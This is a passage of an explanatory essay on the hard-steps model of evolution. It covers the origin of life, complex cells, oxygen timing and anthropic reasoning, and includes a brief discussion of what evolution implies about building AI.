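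*Paulinella chromatophora*, a single-celled amoeba, shows how a step that happened more than once could appear to have happened only once. Plants and algae photosynthesise with chloroplasts, which descend from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a one-time event. But *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bodies from a different lineage of bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago, and some researchers consider them chloroplasts at an early stage of evolution. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had died out in the distant past, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise them as a second origin.

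Mills and colleagues suggest that complex cells may also have arisen more than once. Some puzzling fossils more than 540 million years old could be the remains of other partnerships between microbes, unrelated to the one that led to animals and plants. *Paulinella* supports this only indirectly. It shows that an ancient and apparently unique partnership can happen again, but it was already a complex cell when it took in its bacteria, so it doesn't show that complex cells can arise again.

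In other cases, the first lineage to succeed may stop rivals from getting started. Bacteria have evolved two ways of living on light, one using chlorophyll and the other using retinal, a pigment related to vitamin A. According to *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, the two divide the opportunities so completely that any new system would face established competitors everywhere. Light-harvesting could therefore have only two origins even if it evolves easily where it has no competitors. The same may apply to life, since bacteria would soon eat any self-copying molecule that formed today. However, this explanation needs evidence for each step. Some biologists accept that several kinds of complex cell may once have existed, but consider it ecologically naive to suppose that one kind drove all the others extinct.

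A successful innovation may also destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Life began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthetic organisms later added it to the air, so life probably could not start again on the surface today. Biologists call this pulling up the ladder. Humans may have done something similar by taking over the niche in which other tool-using hominins were evolving, although researchers dispute how much humans contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals.

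We cannot tell from Vermeij's age pattern which of these explanations applies. Old innovations may look unique because evidence of other origins has vanished, or because the first organisms to have them had the longest time to block competitors. Either explanation weakens the inference from "happened once" to "was unlikely". Carter's argument, however, rests on how late humans appeared, so a critic who thinks all five steps were easy still has to explain why they took more than 4 billion years.

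### Windows that open late

Mills and colleagues answer that Earth was unsuitable for most of that time. Carter had treated the planet as equally habitable from the beginning until the Sun made it uninhabitable. But the air contained almost no free oxygen until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, when about half of Earth's history had passed. Oxygen settled near its modern level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed.

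The later candidate steps all need oxygen, but in very different amounts. Complex cells probably needed between 0.001% and 0.4% of today's level. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, humans need more than half of today's level, and open fires need about 88%. So people could not have lived on Earth for long during the first nine-tenths of its history, however quickly evolution worked. Oxygen cannot explain the timing of the two oldest steps. Life may have had to wait for oceans to form and for large meteorite impacts to stop, and photosynthetic bacteria may have had to wait for the seas to cool or for more land to emerge.

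On this account, each step has a window of suitable conditions and may occur fairly soon after the window opens. That would restore the possibility Carter rejected, in which the intrinsic time is short but the delay is long. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Animals may need only 0.1% to 1% of modern oxygen, and by some estimates the atmosphere had reached that level hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. If so, a lack of oxygen does not explain why animals took so long to appear.

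Even if humans had to wait for oxygen, this doesn't explain why oxygen took almost as long to build up as the Sun's lifetime allows. The astrophysicist Mario Livio suggested a possible answer in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* (1999). Life on land needs an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light, and the time this layer takes to form may depend on the star. If so, the biological and stellar timescales would be related, and their similarity would not imply that civilisations are rare.

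Mills and colleagues propose that oxygen was bound to rise eventually once the right kind of photosynthesis existed, perhaps at a rate set by the slow cooling of Earth's interior. They add that other planets may have gone through the same changes much faster. Intelligence could then arise more easily elsewhere, but Earth would be a slow case. If fast planets produce most observers, it is a little surprising that humans live on a slow one. Mills and colleagues accept that the rise of oxygen could have been unlikely, in which case the hard steps would be geological.

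Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of this objection in their own model, by assuming that land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen was high enough and that intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates existed. Fast rates became much more plausible, because both steps now happened soon after they became possible. Even so, more than 60% of the probability remained on rates that would give intelligence less than a 1 in 10¹² chance. This again reflects the wide range of waiting times they allowed at the start. Late windows remove much of Carter's reason for believing in hard steps, but they do not show that the steps were easy.

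Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model. They do not claim to have refuted that model or shown that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. Much of the testing would take place on Earth. Biologists would look for hidden second origins and test whether incumbents really block new ones. Geologists would work out what conditions each step needed and when Earth first provided them. If a step became possible but did not happen for a billion years, the case for calling it hard would be stronger.

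Other planets could provide better evidence, because astronomers can observe them whether or not anyone evolved there. If the origin of life is hard, chemical signs of life should be rare even on planets very like Earth. If the origin of life is easy but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should have atmospheres like that of the early Earth and few should have oxygen. If there are no hard steps, both kinds of atmosphere should be common, with more oxygen on older planets, and signs of technology should be common on planets that are old enough. The argument remains open until such observations are made. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses both models and returns to the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to Carter's original two candidates.

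### From evolution to artificial intelligence

The difficulty of these steps also bears on whether engineers could build intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that they probably could, since evolution had done it without any understanding. Shulman and Bostrom objected that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck, which the selection effect would hide.

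The role of luck in evolution is especially important to anyone planning to evolve intelligence in a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year, with about 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10¹⁶. Better search methods might reduce the requirement by many orders of magnitude, though Shulman and Bostrom could not say how many. If intelligence evolves on only one of a vast number of planets, the engineers would also have to simulate many failures.

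Whether human existence is evidence against such luck depends on which rule you use to reason about your own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since you would find yourself in a room either way. If you then learn that your room is one of the first ten, heads becomes a hundred times more likely than tails. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is itself evidence that there are more observers, so tails starts out a hundred times more likely than heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms then brings the odds back to even.

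Applied to evolution, the self-sampling assumption makes the bare fact of human existence uninformative, as Carter supposed. The self-indication assumption reverses the conclusion of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, but they are reluctant to accept this assumption because it makes an infinite universe practically certain without any astronomical evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that if intelligence arose very easily, most observers would appear early in their planet's history, so the late arrival of humans may favour moderate difficulty even under the self-indication assumption.

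Whitmire has challenged Carter's rule in a different way. As *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) explains, he thinks we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it appeared, when it could still have failed. Carter had compared the situation to a mousetrap too small to catch a rat, which cannot show whether mice or rats are eating the grain. Whitmire replies that the trap might have stayed empty, so catching a mouse is some evidence that mice are common. This is a good reply if Earth was the only place where observers could have arisen. But if the universe has so many planets that some would produce observers whether life is common or rare, the existence of observers does not favor either possibility, and Carter's conclusion stands.

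For those who adopt the self-sampling assumption, Shulman and Bostrom draw on the repeated evolution of complex behaviour in animals as distant as octopuses and crows, and on Carter's timing model, which limits how many hard steps are likely to have happened recently. If there were five hard steps and the last produced humans, the other four should be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated is about 0.5%. For the 560 million years since humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor, the chance is about 41% for at least one step and about 8% for two or more.

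This was encouraging for AI, because engineers can skip most of the earlier steps. Their machines run on electricity and don't need a metabolism, for example. If the hardest problems came before the first nervous systems, engineers may not have to solve them. But the timing doesn't rule out one extremely hard step late in the history of brains. It also wouldn't reveal an early dead end. Nervous systems might usually evolve quickly, but only a rare design might be able to develop into human intelligence. Most planets would then get stuck with the wrong design, and the timeline on the others would look normal. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the self-sampling assumption gave the argument for AI moderate support at best.

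Engineers have since built AI systems that write, program and prove theorems, so there is no longer any need to infer from evolution that capable AI is feasible. They built these systems without replaying evolution. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, still argued that AI research was neglecting evolutionary methods, because natural selection had shaped intelligence for about a billion times longer than a person spends learning. The language models that became widely used soon afterwards got their abilities mainly from training on human-written text.

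Engineers' success in building AI is free of the selection effect that weakens the evidence from human history, because the engineers would still have been there to observe a failure. It counts against the idea that workable algorithms for intelligence are so rare that finding one would take astronomical luck. It is much weaker evidence about how easily natural selection can produce them, since the engineers were already intelligent and had a large written record of human thought to train their systems on. It also has no bearing on the steps before the brain, because building a computer did not require creating life or a complex cell.

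## From chemistry to life

Brandon Carter's first candidate for a hard step was the origin of the genetic code, while most later lists begin with the origin of life, which is a different event. Chemistry could be likely to produce some kind of life even if it is unlikely to produce the kind found on Earth, and any kind of life may be enough to give a planet a chance of producing minds.

A living cell has at least three features that a solution of loose chemicals lacks. Its membrane keeps its molecules together, so a useful molecule benefits the cell that made it. Its metabolism is a network of reactions that uses energy to turn raw materials into more of the cell. Its heredity comes from passing on molecules whose sequence affects what its descendants do, and errors in copying these molecules make some descendants different. Natural selection requires heredity, so it cannot help to produce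 the first system that has it.

In modern cells these features depend on one another. DNA stores the instructions for making proteins, but cells need proteins to copy DNA, and they need energy from metabolism to make either. Any account of life's origin has to explain how this mutual dependence arose.

### RNA first or energy first

RNA, a chain molecule closely related to DNA, stores information in a sequence of four chemical letters. In the early 1980s, Thomas Cech and Sidney Altman found that some RNA molecules also speed up reactions, as many proteins do. According to one account, known as RNA-first, life began with RNA strands that copied other RNA strands, and proteins and DNA came later. The ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in every cell, still uses RNA to join their parts together, which may be a relic of that time.

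If this is right, evolution was likely as soon as copying began, since copying is never perfect and the strands that copied fastest or lasted longest would have become more common. Chance mattered more before then. Something had to make RNA's building blocks, join them into strands and protect the strands from water, which breaks them apart. In 2009 John Sutherland's laboratory made two of the four building blocks from simple molecules that may have existed on the early Earth, though the chemists controlled the order of the steps. The first copier also had to turn up among useless strands. There are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of 40 letters and 10⁶⁰ of 100 letters, so the luck required depends on how short a copier can be and how many sequences would work.

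The rival account starts with energy. At alkaline hydrothermal vents, warm, hydrogen-rich fluid rises through the sea floor and meets sea water, which on the early Earth was more acidic and contained more carbon dioxide. Where thin mineral walls separate the two, the difference in acidity creates a gradient of protons (hydrogen ions). Nearly all cells power themselves with a similar gradient across their membranes. Metals in the walls might have helped hydrogen react with carbon dioxide to form simple organic molecules, and pores in the rock might have served as the first compartments.

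A primitive metabolism would then be likely wherever water, carbon dioxide and the right kind of rock meet, which may happen on many planets. This account leaves heredity to chance. A set of reactions can sustain itself without storing any sequence that could vary, and it is unclear how the reactions in a vent would have led to RNA or anything like it.

Some support for the vents comes from LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of all cells alive today. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, compared the genes of 700 modern microbes and inferred that LUCA lived without oxygen and could probably grow on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. It also had parts of the enzyme that cells use to draw energy from a proton gradient. Weiss, Preiner and colleagues (2018), in *The last universal common ancestor*, likewise found that LUCA's oldest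 genes suggest it resembled the microbes that now live in Earth's crust.

But LUCA was not the first organism. Moody and colleagues estimate that it had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria, and an early immune system. Its way of life may show where life had spread by then, not where it began. *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor* (Delaye, 2024) points out that different methods produce lists of ancient proteins that only partly overlap. The two accounts of life's origin could both be partly right, if a vent or something like it powered the chemistry that made the first RNA. Neither account yet lets us calculate a probability for the whole process, so several researchers have tried to estimate one from the date when life appeared.

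### The inference from an early start

Earth had oceans by about 4.4 billion years ago. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us* (Westall, 2025) describes abundant signs of life in rocks about 3.5 billion years old, and weaker, disputed signs in older ones. Even if life took only a few hundred million years to appear, that would not show that it appears easily. Observers take time to evolve, so they can only find themselves on planets where life began fairly early, whether or not that is typical.

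Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, gave the origin of life a constant rate λ, as Carter had done for hard steps. They calculated how probable it is that life would appear as early as it did, given that it appeared early enough for observers to follow:

P(early | λ) = (1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

Here *a* is the time within which life appeared after Earth became habitable, and *b* is the longest it could have taken while leaving time for observers to evolve. If the rate is very high, this probability is close to 1. If the rate is very low, it is close to *a*/*b*, because a single rare event is equally likely to fall at any point in the available time. Life's early start can therefore favour easy life over extremely rare life by a factor of at most about *b*/*a*. With optimistic values of 0.2 billion years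 for *a* and 3 billion for *b*, the factor is 15. With conservative values of 0.8 and 0.9 billion years, it is 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior, meaning the probabilities given to different rates before considering the dates. Spiegel and Turner tried three priors. Treating all rates up to 1,000 per billion years as equally likely puts nearly all the probability on high rates from the start, and the dates hardly change this. Treating all average waiting times as equally likely favours low rates just as strongly. They preferred a prior that gives equal probability to each tenfold range of rates. With the optimistic dates, and no rate below one origin per thousand billion years, this prior left a 12% chance that the rate is less than one per billion years. Allowing lower rates increases that chance. They also found that an earlier and more confident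 estimate, by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, had in effect assumed that high rates were likely.

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) tried to avoid relying on the prior by comparing only two extremes, life that starts almost at once and life that starts very slowly. He also treated the time intelligence needs to evolve as unknown, and looked for the value that gives the lowest odds in favour of a quick start to life. The odds are lowest when intelligence evolves slowly.

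Let *T* be the time for which Earth stays habitable, and *a* the time before the first evidence of life. If life starts at once and intelligence is slow, intelligence is equally likely to appear at any point in *T*. Nobody knows how long before the first evidence life really began, so the time intelligence took is uncertain by *a*, and the chance of a match is *a*/*T*. If life is slow too, both events have to fall in the right place by luck, and the chance is 2(*a*/*T*)². Dividing the first chance by the second gives odds of *T*/(2*a*) for quick life. With *T* at about 5.3 billion years, the odds depend on which evidence of life one accepts:

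| Earliest evidence accepted | Age in billions of years | Minimum odds for quick life |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered structures in Greenland, possibly built by microbes | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon inside a zircon crystal from Australia | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Estimated date of LUCA | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

The last figure, from *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025), is the only one above 10 to 1, a common threshold for "strong evidence". The 2020 analysis also gave odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare.

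The odds of 13 to 1 depend on when LUCA lived. Moody and colleagues estimated that date from genes that had duplicated before LUCA. Both copies went through the same later splits between lineages, so each fossil date could calibrate the family tree twice. Their best estimate was 4.2 billion years ago, with a 95% interval from 4.09 to 4.33 and a wider range across methods that reaches down to 3.94. Kipping's formula gives odds of about 8 to 1 if the date is 4.09 billion years ago, and about 6 to 1 if it is 3.94. *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, a 2026 study, assumes a wider range, in which LUCA's descendants first diverged at any time between 4.4 and 3.5 billion years ago.

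Westall notes that the collision that formed the Moon, which would have sterilised Earth, may have happened as late as 4.36 billion years ago. If oceans followed by 4.34 billion years ago and the date of LUCA is right, life had at most 140 million years to appear, and Kipping's odds rise to about 19 to 1. But a cell with 2,600 proteins would also have had to evolve in that time, which may be a reason to doubt LUCA's date.

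### Why one early start cannot settle the matter

Odds of 13 to 1 measure only how far people should revise the opinion they began with. Someone who thought life was 1,000 times more likely to start very slowly than quickly should still favour a slow start by about 77 to 1. Kipping's 13 is also close to the 15 that Spiegel and Turner got from their optimistic dates. The newer result is stronger mainly because the early date now has more support, and the method still cannot rule out that life is rare.

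Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show how the rival calculations are related by separating the evidence into three parts: that any observers exist, that observers on Earth appeared when they did, and that life began when it did. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, used only the date when life began, and Kipping added the date when observers appeared. None of these calculations excludes a very low rate for the origin of life. The existence of observers counts against a rate only if the rate is so low that the universe would probably contain no observers. Above that limit, life could be common or exist only on Earth.

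Earth may also be a poor sample. Observers mostly live on planets that produce them readily, and Spiegel and Turner point out that life would tend to start early on those planets. Kipping adds that Earth-like conditions may be rare.

A second, independent origin would be much better evidence, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded. If the rate at which life arises is already low, making it a million times lower would make a second origin a million times less probable but would hardly change when the first probably occurred. Life on Mars would count as a second origin only if life had not travelled from one planet to the other.

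### The genetic code as a possible accident

Even if astronomers found life on many planets, its biochemistry might differ from ours. The genetic code is the clearest example of a feature that could have been different. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets either specifies one of 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, or marks the end of the protein. Small adapter molecules match triplets to amino acids. Almost all life uses the same code, but biologists have engineered cells in which altered adapters change what a triplet specifies.

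Francis Crick suggested in 1968 that the genetic code might be a frozen accident. The first assignments may have been arbitrary, but once cells relied on many proteins, changing the meaning of one triplet would have altered most of those proteins at once. Cells would then have kept the code even if it was no better than the alternatives. The code is not completely frozen, since mitochondria and a few microbes use slightly different versions.

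Similar triplets in the code tend to specify chemically similar amino acids, so many errors do little damage. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst used a computer to shuffle the amino acids among the code's existing groups of triplets, and found that only about one arrangement in a million limited the damage better. Selection may therefore have improved the code before it froze. But there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such arrangements, so one in a million still leaves more than two trillion that would limit the damage at least as well.

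An error-resistant code may thus be quite likely to evolve, even if this particular one was extremely unlikely. The same may be true of handedness. Amino acids can exist in two mirror-image forms, and cells build their proteins from the left-handed ones. In principle, a mirror image of a whole cell should work equally well.

All life shares these features, but this does not prove that life began only once. *Looking for the Last Universal Common Ancestor (LUCA)* mentions two other possibilities: early organisms of separate origin may have exchanged genes until they formed a single population, or only one of several lineages may have survived.

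### Self-replicators in random code

Researchers can't observe the origin of life in the ancient sea, but *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a computer simulation in which they watched copying begin. The simulation started with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into one string and ran it. A running program could copy or change any byte in the joined string, including its own. The computer then separated the halves and returned them to the soup. The simulation did not reward programs for copying themselves or for anything else.

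Self-replicating programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. In 1,000 runs stopped after 128 epochs, they took over only three times, so they had rarely been present from the start. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted a working replicator, it took over within 128 epochs only 22% of the time, so replicators probably often died out before they could spread. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, and the researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

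The same Google team has since revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a replicator before it spreads. In a variant of the original soup, the first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million programs. Random generation took 29 million strings, but only 450,000 when about half the bytes were instructions, and 94,000 after one more adjustment to the mix. Interaction was therefore not needed to find a replicator, but a replicator could not take over without it. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had also found self-replicating programs by random search.

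The programming language mattered even more. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicators appeared, although planted ones spread easily. A system that can support replicators may therefore still be very unlikely to produce one. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, and still none appeared. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 25 bytes, the same as the number of possible RNA sequences of 100 letters.

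These experiments show that copying can begin without a designer or a goal, and that its chances depend strongly on the rules and the ingredients. They don't show how likely it is to begin in chemistry. The successful languages already had instructions that copied data perfectly, whereas chemists still have to explain how copying began. The computer also supplied the energy and kept each string intact, so the programs needed neither a metabolism nor a compartment.

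### What the origin of life leaves open about minds

Octopuses, crows and people all have the same genetic code, and so do oak trees and bacteria. Biochemistry shared by organisms with and without brains can't determine much about how a mind works. A different biochemistry might affect a mind indirectly, for example through the temperatures an animal could survive or the speed of its nerves. But there is no obvious reason why reassigning a few triplets, or reversing the handedness of every amino acid, would change what an animal can learn or how it represents a landscape.

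Heredity has slightly more to do with motives. Lineages that fail to feed or reproduce disappear, so living things tend to pursue what keeps their lineage going. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, argue that goal-directed problem-solving existed long before nervous systems, if a goal is just a state that a system works to reach. In their example, a bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person may try to stabilise world food prices over the next century. Both descend from LUCA, so the differences between their goals arose after life began.

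## Complex cells and sexual reproduction

LUCA's descendants include bacteria and archaea, two groups of microbes that look much alike but differ in chemistry. Biologists call both prokaryotes. Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms have a more complex kind of cell, the eukaryotic cell, which keeps its DNA in a nucleus and has several other membrane-bound compartments, including mitochondria, which release energy from food. Every organism with a brain consists of eukaryotic cells, so minds on Earth depended on the evolution of these cells. Sexual reproduction probably evolved during the same transition.

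### How two cells became one

Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that came to live inside another cell, and most still have a little DNA of their own. The bacterium was an alphaproteobacterium, a group that also includes the parasite that causes typhus. The host was probably one of the Asgard archaea, which biologists discovered in 2015 and which have many genes once known only from eukaryotes.

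On one common account, the two partners first lived side by side, and the archaeon fed on hydrogen that the bacterium gave off as waste. Biologists disagree about how the bacterium got inside. The host may have swallowed it, as an amoeba swallows food, or entangled it in long protrusions like those of living Asgard archaea. The bacterium's descendants then lost many genes they no longer needed, while other genes moved into the host's DNA. The host came to make most of the bacteria's proteins, which entered the bacteria through an import system in their membranes, and eventually neither partner could live alone.

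According to *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (Lane, 2011), all known eukaryotes almost certainly share one ancestor. They have the same kind of pores in the nucleus and the same two-step cell division for making eggs and sperm. Many of their introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt genes without coding for protein, are in the same places. Those places have no obvious selective advantage, so common descent explains the match better than convergence does.

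Mills and colleagues suggest that other complex cells may have arisen and died out, but Lane doubts it. At least 1,000 species of simple single-celled eukaryotes live without ordinary mitochondria, so organisms of intermediate complexity can survive. Genetic studies have shown that the ancestors of these species had mitochondria and lost them, although biologists once thought that the species dated from before the merger. If each species had been as likely to evolve from a prokaryote as from a more complex cell, the chance that all 1,000 came from more complex cells would be about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Many of the species inherited the loss from shared ancestors, so Lane also gives a figure for 20 independent cases, about one in a million (½²⁰). These odds overstate the strength of the argument, because losing a structure is usually easier than evolving it. Still, no known prokaryote has moved into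 this way of life since.

Prokaryotes also rarely get inside other prokaryotes. Lane knew of only two living examples, and neither has led to anything like a complex cell.

### The argument from energy

Lane and Martin (2010) proposed in *The energetics of genome complexity* that prokaryotes stay simple because they lack the energy to express more genes. Copying DNA takes only about 2% of a growing microbe's energy, but making proteins takes about 75%. A cell expressing ten times as many genes would therefore need close to ten times the power.

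The average bacterium in their data runs on 0.49 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) and has about 5,000 genes. The average protozoan, a single-celled eukaryote, runs on 2,286 picowatts and has about 20,000. The protozoan therefore has roughly 1,200 times as much power per gene.

Lane and Martin's better-known figure of 200,000 comes from comparing the protozoan with an imaginary bacterium. If the bacterium had 20,000 genes but no more power, the gap in power per gene would grow to about 4,600-fold. If it were also 50 times longer in every direction, its volume would grow by a factor of 50³, and so would the number of genome copies it needed to supply that volume with proteins. But bacteria generate energy at their outer membrane, whose area would grow only by a factor of 50². Power per gene would therefore fall by another factor of 50, widening the gap to about 230,000-fold.

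Real giant bacteria seem to face this problem. *Epulopiscium*, which lives in the guts of surgeonfish and grows to 0.6 millimetres, has as many as 200,000 copies of its genome, all close to the membrane. By Lane's figures, that amounts to 760 billion letters of DNA. A large amoeba may have as many mitochondrial genomes, but they total only 6 billion letters because each has shrunk to a few essential genes. Lane and Martin think some genes must stay beside the membrane to control energy production, so a bacterium that folded more membrane into its interior would need more full genomes there. A captured bacterium could lose most of its genome and still supply energy.

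Lane estimated that if 200,000 captured bacteria each stopped making 200 unnecessary proteins, at 1,000 copies apiece, the host cell would save about 50 trillion molecules of ATP, which cells use for energy. The host could use that energy to build new structures, such as a moving internal skeleton.

The figure of 1,200 compares measured averages, but the figure of 200,000 describes a hypothetical cell. The nearest real case is *Epulopiscium*, which is only one kind of bacterium. *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* points out that the measurements covered 55 prokaryotes and only 12 eukaryotes. Power per gene can also mislead, because the cells differ so much in size. The average protozoan weighs about 15,000 times as much as the average bacterium, uses about a third as much power per gram, and has only four times as many genes. Much of its extra power per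 gene must go into making more protein to fill a larger cell.

### The replies

Lynch and Marinov (2017), in *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, compared how much energy cells of different sizes need to grow. Building a cell of volume V (in cubic micrometres) takes about 27V^0.97 billion ATP molecules, so a cell a thousand times larger takes about 800 times as much ATP. Bacteria and eukaryotes fall on the same line, with no jump where mitochondria appear.

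Lynch and Marinov also questioned whether a shortage of membrane limits the energy supply of bacteria. The enzyme that makes ATP covers only about 1% of a bacterium's surface. If surface area were the limit, larger bacteria should gain mass more slowly for their size, but they do not. Building mitochondrial membranes directly takes about 5% of a eukaryotic cell's energy budget for growth, or about 15% counting the energy that the cell could have extracted from the raw materials. Lynch and Marinov concluded that any early boost from mitochondria was at best cancelled out later.

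*Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2018) reported irregularities in the data behind Lynch and Marinov's analysis. Lynch and Marinov replied that they had already dealt with the problem and that their conclusions stood. Schavemaker and Muñoz-Gómez took a middle position in *The role of mitochondrial energetics in the origin and diversification of eukaryotes* (2022). Using Lynch and Marinov's data, they found that the number of ATP-making enzymes rises about 18-fold for every tenfold increase in the cell's surface area. Small cells have room to spare, but a large enough prokaryote might run out of surface for these enzymes, and mitochondria would remove that limit. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* (2025) again defends the importance of energy from mitochondria.

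Mitochondria may therefore have helped cells grow large, but the evidence does not show that a small cell needed them to start becoming complex. The order in which the parts of the cell evolved may be better evidence on that question.

In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (2025), Kay, Spang and colleagues tried to establish whether the host cell became complex before or after it merged with a bacterium. They studied genes that duplicated before the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes, since one copy of a duplicated gene can take on a new function. They dated duplications in 135 gene families by counting differences between the copies and calibrating the rate of change with fossils. They estimate that the host's lineage separated from other known archaea about 3 billion years ago, that the merger was under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, and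 that the common ancestor lived between 1.8 and 1.67 billion years ago. About 85% of the duplications in genes from archaea came before the merger, including duplications of genes for the cell's skeleton, its internal transport and the working of the nucleus. The researchers conclude that the host was already complex when the bacterium arrived.

Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, reached a compatible result by tracing the origins of eukaryotic genes. Asgard archaea were the most likely source of most of the cell's core systems, while the alphaproteobacterium contributed mainly genes for energy production. One difficulty is that eukaryotes have bacterial-type membranes, so any archaeal host would have had to replace its membrane chemistry.

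However, an old gene does not prove that a structure is old. A duplication date is only the earliest time the copies could have taken on separate functions, and an Asgard gene could have found its present use after the merger. Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, adds that the dates themselves may be wrong. The bacterium used oxygen, which produces by-products that damage DNA, and the host had never had to cope with them. A burst of mutations could then look like hundreds of millions of years of slow change. Speijer also asks what happened to the descendants of these complex hosts that never acquired a bacterium, since nobody has found any. The Asgard archaea that biologists have grown in the laboratory have no internal compartments. Finding one with a nucleus would strongly support Kay and colleagues.

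### A threshold in the length of genes

A further proposal treats the complex cell as the solution to a search problem. Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, started from the idea that genes lengthen by multiplication, for example when a mutation duplicates part of one. Average gene length then grows exponentially:

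L(t) = L₀e^(kt)

They estimate that L₀, the average in LUCA, was about 554 DNA letters, and that k is about 0.001 per million years.

They then compared average gene and protein lengths in 6,519 living species. Each amino acid is coded by three letters of DNA, so an uninterrupted gene of 900 letters codes for a protein of 300 amino acids. Genes and proteins lengthen together in this way until the average gene has about 1,500 letters. After that, average protein length levels off at about 500 amino acids, while genes keep growing by adding DNA that does not code for protein. The average human gene has about 68,000 letters. Cells can use the additional DNA to control a gene or to make several different proteins from that gene.

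Muro and colleagues suggest that evolution could no longer find much longer useful proteins, because the number of possible sequences grows so fast with length. Noncoding DNA offered a way to become more complex without longer proteins. They measure the difficulty of the search as the time per letter of gene length, t/L(t). This peaks at t = 1/k, when L is e times L₀, or about 1,500 letters. That would have been about a billion years after LUCA, or 2.6 billion years ago if LUCA lived 3.6 billion years ago.

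The match between the calculated length and the observed threshold is the best evidence for this theory. The peak itself is not evidence, since t/L(t) peaks for any exponential growth. The date depends on LUCA's age, which Moody and colleagues put at 4.2 billion years. *Protein length distribution is remarkably uniform across the tree of life* supports the levelling off, with a median of 353 amino acids in eukaryotes and 270 in bacteria. But Muro and colleagues acknowledge that the data come only from living species. Bacteria have also had just as long since LUCA without crossing the threshold. The theory may explain what kind of change could get past the limit, but it doesn't explain why only one lineage got past it.

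Which of these accounts is right affects what complex life on other planets would require. If Lane and Martin are right, it requires a rare merger in which one partner then shrinks in the right way. If Kay and colleagues are right, much of the complexity came from gene duplication, which is common, and a merger might matter only later or only for large cells. Nobody can yet estimate the probability of either route.

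### How sex works and what it costs

Most human cells contain two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm with only one set. The cell first copies its chromosomes. Matching chromosomes from the two parents then pair up and exchange stretches of DNA, which is called recombination. The cell then divides twice. When an egg and a sperm fuse, the offspring again has two sets. Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes, so even without recombination one person could produce eggs or sperm with 2²³, or about 8.4 million, different combinations of chromosomes.

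Sexual reproduction has disadvantages. Animals have to find mates, often at some risk from predators, and recombination can break up combinations of genes that worked well. *Oxygen, life forms, and the evolution of sexes in multicellular eukaryotes* also describes the "cost of males". In most animals only females produce young, so a sexual female puts about half her effort into sons, who produce none. A female that clones herself has only daughters, and can have twice as many of them.

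Suppose that one female in 1,000 reproduces this way and that her lineage doubles relative to the others every generation. After n generations, its share of the population is:

2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 999)

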